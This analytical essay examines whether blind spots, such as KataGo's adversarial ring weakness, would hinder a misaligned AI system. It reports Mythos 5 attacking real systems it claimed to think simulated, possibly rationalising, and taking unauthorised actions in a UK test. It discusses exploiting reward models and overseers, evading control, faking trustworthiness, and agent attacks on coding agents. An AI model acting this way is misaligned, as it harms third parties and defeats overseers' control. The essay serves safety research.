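It isn't certain that this was an honest mistake. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), attributed the attacks to the models' belief that their targets were part of the simulation. By September the company thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. When researchers edited the transcript to make the simulation less plausible, Mythos 5 admitted more possible harm but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence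 was unambiguous. Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that it was sometimes less sure than it claimed. It may have been rationalising what it was going to do anyway. If so, this would be one of the kinds of incompetence that *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* gives as a reason to worry more about AI.

These models were not seeking power either. They stuck to the exercise, did not try to hide anything, and ran without the usual safeguards. But the faulty setup does not fully explain their behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test, where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

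The four cases prove that a model can misjudge its situation badly and still act competently and harmfully, but they don't show how often misjudgements hinder an attack. Anthropic searched some 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, and reported those in which it had gained access to real systems. This search would miss attacks that a misjudgement stopped early.

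### Repair and avoidance

Unlike a frozen copy of KataGo, a more general system might learn from a failure, retrain on similar cases, hand the task to someone else, or avoid situations it doesn't understand.

A misaligned system that runs into its blind spots only by chance would find them easier to repair than KataGo's developers did, because the developers faced a new adversary after every fix. If the system fixes the version of a problem it has met, the next version may not come up for years. Narrow repairs would therefore protect it fairly well, even though they are a poor defence against someone looking for gaps.

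People would also do much of the repair work. One commenter on titotal's post argued that the first version that works well enough to do anything will also have been debugged enough to be a threat. Another commenter, on *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, expects people to keep fixing failures, because this makes AI more useful, until only the unforeseeable ones remain.

Developers have already reduced the fault behind the 2026 incidents. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training probably explain the improvement. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true in this test.

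To repair a blind spot on its own, or to avoid it, a system needs some sign that it exists. In the discussion of *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, one participant argued that a system with a good understanding of its situation would know its own shortcomings. If it couldn't do a backflip, for example, it would avoid plans that require one, or first get people to teach it without arousing suspicion. Titotal replied that the system could not avoid every step it might fail at, because a plan to gain power involves many people, who are unpredictable, and at some point it would have to take its chances.

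The evidence on self-knowledge favours titotal so far, since vision-language models could barely tell which of their own skills were weaker. But a system that can read could look up how similar systems perform, which is a much better guide. It could also be wary of anything unlike its past experience, without knowing exactly what it gets wrong. It would then miss many opportunities, and the approach would work only if it recognised unfamiliar situations, whereas KataGo evaluates a dying ring as safe.

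A system can get around a blind spot by delegating the step to a helper that doesn't share it, such as a short program that counts liberties in Go. A copy of the system would probably make the same mistake, and so might a different system with similar training. The monitor accepted Mythos 5's account of its surroundings, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on similar systems as checks.

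One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* thinks that errors will almost vanish at very high levels of intelligence, because the system could test its plans in detailed simulations. KataGo also tests its moves in simulation, through tree search, but it still loses ring-shaped groups of stones. Simulating a plan removes an error only if the simulation doesn't contain the same error. Testing plans in the real world avoids this problem, but it takes time and people may notice.

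### People have blind spots too

Humans misjudge many things and still dominate the planet. A commenter on *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* notes that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, and asks whether such mistakes affect people's superiority over chimpanzees. They don't, because chimpanzees cannot understand human errors well enough to exploit them, and very few of those errors concern anything that matters in a conflict with chimpanzees.

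The example of humanity is a good answer to the claim that blind spots make a system harmless, but it is weaker as a prediction about a particular AI system. Humanity gained its position over thousands of generations, despite many failures, and no single person or plan had to succeed. Individuals who try to seize a country often fail, sometimes through elementary mistakes, and seldom get a second chance. A single AI system that has to stay hidden until it wins is more like one of these individuals than like humanity. If millions of copies were working in the economy and could gain influence gradually, humanity would be the better comparison.

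People may also get more warning of their mistakes than AI systems do. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, points out that human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, get worse with tiredness, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Someone who is bad at calculus usually knows it and can ask for help. The essay describes language models' errors as scattered across topics. That description fits careless slips better than it fits failures on visual questions that every model tested gets wrong every time. In either case, the system gets less warning than a person would, which makes its mistakes harder to avoid.

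### What a delay would be worth

Titotal concludes only that flaws in early systems might give people enough time to get alignment "at least good enough to avert extinction". *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* predicts even less benefit from errors, which it says would reduce the risk of deliberate killing a little at first and hardly at all in the long run, because defeating humanity would soon no longer be at the limit of a superintelligent system's abilities.

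In a reply to another of titotal's essays, *The bullseye framework*, Seth Herd accepts that its arguments support a longer wait for dangerous AI and a lower probability of catastrophe. He objects that many people who already hold those views are still very worried, and that showing alignment is possible doesn't show that people will achieve it.

A delay could be useful if flawed systems helped with alignment research in the meantime. One participant in the discussion of *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* imagined a misaligned system that is superhumanly good at alignment research, does it well to appear trustworthy, and is too incompetent at other things to take over. The participant was sceptical but gave this combination at least a 10% chance of being possible. It would require very uneven abilities, since a system that understands how people might control AI also understands a good deal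 about how to escape that control.

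## Whether people could use blind spots against a misaligned system

A misaligned system may go a long time without running into its blind spots by chance. To benefit from one, people would have to find it and steer the system into it, as Wang's team did with KataGo.

### What leverage would take

Several favourable conditions held at once when researchers attacked KataGo. People facing a hostile AI system could count on few of them.

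| What people need | Against KataGo | Against a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| A copy to study | Anyone can download one | The developer has one; other people may not |
| A target that stays fixed | The network was frozen | The system may retrain itself or build a successor |
| Enough trials | About a million training games | Few, if a failed trial alerts the system |
| A method people can carry out | A good amateur can learn it | Unknown, though people could use software too |
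| Transfer to the system they face | Partial, and better for a person than for the trained adversary | Depends on how similar the systems are |
| A decisive result before the hole closes | Capturing the ring usually wins the game | The system may lose little and then repair itself |

These conditions depend on each other, because without copies people would also lack trials. A million games against a single live opponent would take 114 years at one game an hour, day and night. A thousand copies playing at the same time would finish them in about six weeks.

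People might get to use a blind spot only once, so that use would need to be decisive. Kellin Pelrine could beat the same program game after game because it did not learn from its losses. A system that did learn from a loss might not lose to the same attack again, since *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that defending against any one fixed attack was quick and easy.

### Could people find one in time?

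In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the attack team's 2023 article, one reader took the result as a sign that AI progress would stall. The pseudonymous writer gwern read it "as the opposite in terms of safety", arguing that an attack is no use if nobody can find it. Researchers can often find attacks on image classifiers in seconds, but the team took so long to find the cyclic attack that it nearly gave up, even though it could search as much as it liked against a fixed opponent.

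Gwern also thought the difficulty would hurt well-behaved systems more than hostile ones. A company that sells access to a safe model handles so many requests that an attacker could hide a search for weaknesses among them, and the attack might need to work only once. The company could rotate several models to make any one exploit less reliable, but that costs money or reduces performance. A hostile system that improves itself would regularly train larger successors, which gwern expected to be mostly immune to old exploits. Gwern doubted that such a system would let people run slow experiments on it or give them copies of its earlier versions.

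Another participant replied that people could have found the ring trick without an algorithm. The idea that a program might lose track of a circular group's liberties would probably be among the first thousand players came up with. If each idea took one player a week to test, 100 good players could test them all in ten weeks. The participant thought morale would be the main problem, because players might not try hard enough after weeks of failed ideas. A thousand players testing one idea each might do better. Nobody can run this experiment now, because players already know about the ring trick.

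Gwern replied that the answer hardly matters for safety, because people defending a safe model would have to find other exploits besides the circle trick, and people fighting a hostile model would need a copy of it before they could start their ten weeks of testing. Gwern argued that by the time they had a copy, it would be too late.

Gwern also doubted that the players would succeed. Open-source Go programs had been available for about six years, and many players would have been interested in tactics that work only against computers, yet none had found this one. People also tend to miss the same things. If twenty reviewers each had an even chance of missing a software fault, and their misses were independent, all twenty would miss it only about once in a million times, and software would have hardly any faults left. Automated methods find different faults. Fuzzing, which feeds a program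 huge numbers of unusual inputs, often finds many faults in software that people have reviewed for decades. Gwern cited a case from that same day, in which a researcher's slightly novel use of fuzzing had exposed a serious flaw in AMD processors several years old.

The history of the ring trick gives each side some support. David Wu had noticed the misjudgement by about 2021, so a person could come up with the idea. Testing whether a program misjudges a position also takes much less than a week, because a player can set up the position and read the program's estimate. But as far as anyone knows, nobody turned the error into a way of winning until the adversary did. The ten-week estimate also relies on hindsight, because it is easy to put an idea on the list when you already know it works.

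Gwern's point about access holds even if the other participant was right about Go players, because those players could have run their tests only if they had the programs. People without a copy of a hostile system would have to practise on something similar.

### Practising on a relative

The trained adversary won only about one game in twenty against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and gwern concluded that exploits are highly specific to one model. An experienced Go player in the same discussion disagreed, saying that the programs all misjudge the same final positions but choose differently among nearly equal moves. According to this player, the adversary had memorised KataGo's choices, and even after reaching a winning position, it often made several blunders that KataGo was unlikely to punish. Another program might happen to play a move that ruined the plan without detecting the danger.

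The same player says that most people set up the ring less reliably than the adversary, because they have not memorised how a particular program plays, but that once they have a winning position they almost always close off every escape. Their skill should therefore carry over to a new opponent better than the adversary's.

Pelrine's experience fits this explanation. He adapted the attack to Leela Zero after a few games of trial and error and then won frequently. People might manage a few games against a live opponent, but not a million. Pelrine's success is the best evidence in Go that people could prepare on one system and then beat another. However, Leela Zero did not change between games, it had learned in much the same way as KataGo, and Pelrine risked nothing by losing.

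The evidence on whether blind spots persist in a system's successors is mixed. An attack that worked on an early KataGo network did poorly against later ones, as gwern would expect, but the misjudgement of rings survived both years of ordinary training and the attempts to repair it. A hostile system that kept retraining would therefore probably escape an attack that depended on its exact behaviour, but it could keep the underlying misjudgement until it learned what to train on. People who understood the misjudgement could exploit it until then, though doing so might show the system what to correct.

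### While the developer still has control

All the conditions for using a blind spot are easiest to meet while the developer still controls the system. The developer has a copy, can freeze it, and can test it as often as the budget allows, without the copy retaining any memory of the tests it failed.

In a 2023 discussion of research plans by FAR AI, the organisation behind the Go attacks, one commenter called adversarial examples (inputs designed to make an AI system fail) a weapon that people could use against AI. Such weaknesses might make it hard for a system to keep secrets. If people suspected that it had broken into a server, for example, they could look for an input that made it admit this. They would then need to examine the server, because a system tricked into confessing may also confess to things it never did.

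This use needs no decisive blow. Evidence that a system had misbehaved could be enough for its developer to stop using it.

The commenter suggested that developers might ideally make AI robust in general but leave a few secret weaknesses. FAR AI replied that a deliberately planted weakness could be cryptographically hard to discover for anyone who did not know how its makers had built it. But criminals or other misaligned systems might exploit a system's weaknesses too. FAR AI also expected the weaknesses to be useful only for a short time, since a system capable enough to be dangerous might soon be able to repair itself. The commenter agreed that making AI robust would probably do more good than harm.

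### Overseers have blind spots too

People also rely on AI systems to train and check other AI systems, and a misaligned system could benefit from blind spots in the systems overseeing it. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* gives this as a reason to take the Go result seriously, and FAR AI set out the full argument in 2023.

In this argument, a main system acts in the world, and helpers train or check it. A common helper is the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the main system's answers, the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the main system then trains to get high scores from the reward model. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, training pushes the main system towards giving it. This can happen even if the main system has no hostile goal. The main system also does not need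 to be very sophisticated, since a program that plays Go like a novice could exploit KataGo.

Reward models for language have given high scores to gibberish. One system also fooled human judges by learning to look as though it was grasping an object when it was not.

FAR AI considered the risk highest when the helper supplies the training signal, and lower when a tool only audits a finished model, because the model gets no reward for fooling the tool and no chance to practise. This protection weakens if developers adjust the training and try again whenever a model fails an audit, because a model that eventually passes may only have become better at satisfying the audit.

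Some proposals would strengthen an overseer by letting it think longer or consult copies of itself. FAR AI compared this to tree search, which helped KataGo but did not make it immune to adversarial attacks.

### Three futures for robustness

FAR AI considered scenarios in which researchers make AI robust before it transforms the world, afterwards, or never. It set a low bar, counting a system as robust if nobody could in practice exploit it to catastrophic effect. Someone could still trick such a system to get 10% more from it in a trade, or to divert most of its resources for a while, as long as this did no permanent harm.

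Robustness might come early, through a new insight or gradual progress, which FAR AI considered the best case. Even if it came only just in time, most problems with overseers would arise while people could still judge AI systems' work and correct the mistakes.

If robustness comes later, it might be because AI has made the problem more urgent and research cheaper. FAR AI cited cryptography as a precedent, where people broke one cipher after another until modern ones resisted attack. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, still seemed secure in practice. AI has since begun to find new cryptographic attacks, so the precedent is a little less reassuring than it was in 2023. Until robustness is solved, though, developers would have to train very capable systems with overseers that those systems could exploit.

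The problem may also never be solved, because better AI helps attackers as much as defenders. Human intelligence has not made people robust to manipulation, and some cult members have given up their possessions, freedom or even lives. In this future, people or other AI systems could trick even a well-meaning AI into causing harm. FAR AI thought the threat of retaliation might keep the peace, but that this peace would be unstable because it is often hard to tell who is behind a cyberattack. The alternatives it considered were a single AI system strong enough to hold off the others, or agreements between systems.

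One commenter pointed out that the definition of success doesn't distinguish a system that cannot be exploited from one that nobody will exploit. Under that definition, an exploitable AI that had taken over the world would count as robust, because nobody would be left who could exploit it.

People who hope to use blind spots against a hostile system would probably fare worst in the future where robustness comes late. The hostile system might fix its own blind spots first, while people still depended on overseers that had them. If nobody ever achieves robustness, at least both sides remain vulnerable.

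### Does it only cost more feedback?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought FAR AI had exaggerated the danger from exploitable overseers. In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* and in an earlier exchange with Adam Gleave, he argued that ordinary RLHF already works despite flaws in the reward model. When the main system finds an answer that the reward model overrates, human raters see that answer and mark it down. The reward model is then updated with their ratings, and training continues. The reward model therefore only has to be right about the kinds of answers that the main system currently gives. Its blind spots would mean that developers need more human feedback, but they already have good commercial reasons to reduce the amount they need. As far as Greenblatt could tell, larger models also need less feedback.

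Both of them mentioned another safeguard, a penalty on the main system for moving away from the model it started as. With the standard penalty, fully optimised training gives each answer a probability proportional to

p × e^(r/β)

where p is the probability that the original model gave the answer, r is the reward model's score, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a good answer half the time and an absurd one once in a million times, but the reward model scores the absurd answer 5 points higher. With β = 1, the trained system gives about 3,400 good answers for every absurd one. With β = 0.25, it gives nearly a thousand absurd answers for every good one. A strong penalty therefore keeps the reward model's mistakes from mattering much, but it also limits how much the main system can learn from the reward model.

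Gleave agreed that for ordinary RLHF the problem was mostly one of feedback, but thought the amount needed could be enormous. Suppose bad answers vary in ten ways, with two options each. A reward model that learns how each variation matters might need about ten corrections, but one that must be corrected on every combination needs 1,024. Gleave expected training to require more feedback as it moved from bringing out skills a model already had to teaching it skills beyond those of people.

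He was more worried about work that people cannot judge, because they could offer no corrections and the overseer would have to withstand the attack alone. He suggested that an overseer might learn to answer "I don't know" when given a suspicious input, which could be easier than judging every input correctly. He also feared that rewarding bad behaviour even for a while might strengthen a part of the system that worked against people, and that later corrections might teach that part to hide rather than remove it. Greenblatt doubted that occasional training on such mistakes would much affect how a system behaved elsewhere.

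The Go experiments support both to some extent. KataGo had to learn about rings almost one variety at a time, which is the inefficient kind of learning that Gleave feared. But after every repair it soon beat its current adversary in nearly every game, which is all that Greenblatt's argument requires. The repairs worked because the rules of Go determine who won, so every correction was right. Greenblatt's argument is therefore strongest where people can tell good work from bad, and much weaker where they can't and have to rely on the overseer.

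To make correction safer, Gleave proposed that after people correct the reward model, developers could return the main system to its state before it learned the exploit and retrain it with the corrected model. The final system would keep nothing it had learned from the faulty rewards. This would take more feedback and computation, but the overseer would not have to withstand every attack the first time, as long as people noticed the exploit.

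### Who gains, and what AI agents change

Blind spots help whoever can experiment on a target that cannot change quickly. A developer has this advantage over a model before release, and outsiders have it over a released model between updates. A system in training can have it over its reward model, which scores many answers between corrections. If a hostile system escaped and could retrain itself, it would probably have the advantage over people, who replace their software and institutions slowly.

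People also leave many weaknesses unfixed. A participant in the discussion of FAR AI's plans pointed out that even a sensible organisation may not fix a weakness if exploiting it isn't worth anyone's time. A sudden increase in attackers' ability or potential gain could make many such weaknesses worth exploiting at once.

In 2023 gwern and the other participant disagreed about whether people could search well enough. AI agents now do much of that work. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, describes what he calls "AI grinding", in which AI generates large numbers of hypotheses and people trust none until it has been tested. This is close to the plan of testing a thousand ideas, without the problem of morale. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes AI finding new attacks in cryptography with little detailed guidance, and says that checking results has become the bottleneck.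 Checking is easy in Go because the winner is clear, but it would be much harder to confirm that a trick would work on a hostile system that people could not test.

Agents can also find weaknesses in other AI systems with few trials. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), an AI agent searched for reusable weaknesses in the widely used agents Claude Code and Codex, running three different models. It needed 594 queries for one and 634 for the other, fewer than any rival method. With one attempt per new test case, its attacks succeeded 47% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best rival. The rivals used a different model to generate their attacks, so the difference may not be due entirely to the method. A few hundred queries is still far more realistic than a million games, although these agents were not trying to avoid study.

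In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed methods for attacking language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, and methods developed on some models also worked on an unrelated, much larger one. People could therefore develop attacks in advance on their own models. But these methods need access to a model's internal workings, so people could not use them on a hostile system whose weights they did not have.

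Similarity between a hostile system and the models people still had would help both sides. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that attacks carry over between models with a shared structure, and that a checker built like the system it checks is not independent of it. People could look for the hostile system's weaknesses in their own models, but the system could also look for its overseers' weaknesses in itself, with unlimited access and no risk of detection. Using different kinds of overseers would reduce that advantage.

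*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents give attackers an advantage, because attackers can use them to make many cheap attempts in parallel and target obscure systems that were once not worth the effort. It recommends that defenders use agents to attack their own systems first. This seems most promising for ordinary software. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used one agent-based method to find flaws in Windows drivers, the Linux kernel, device firmware and web applications. Programmers can often fix such a flaw and send the same fix to every copy, whereas retraining KataGo against one kind of ring left it vulnerable to others. A hostile system trying to spread would probably have to break into ordinary computers, so people may gain more from using agents to secure those computers in advance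 than from searching for a blind spot in the hostile system.
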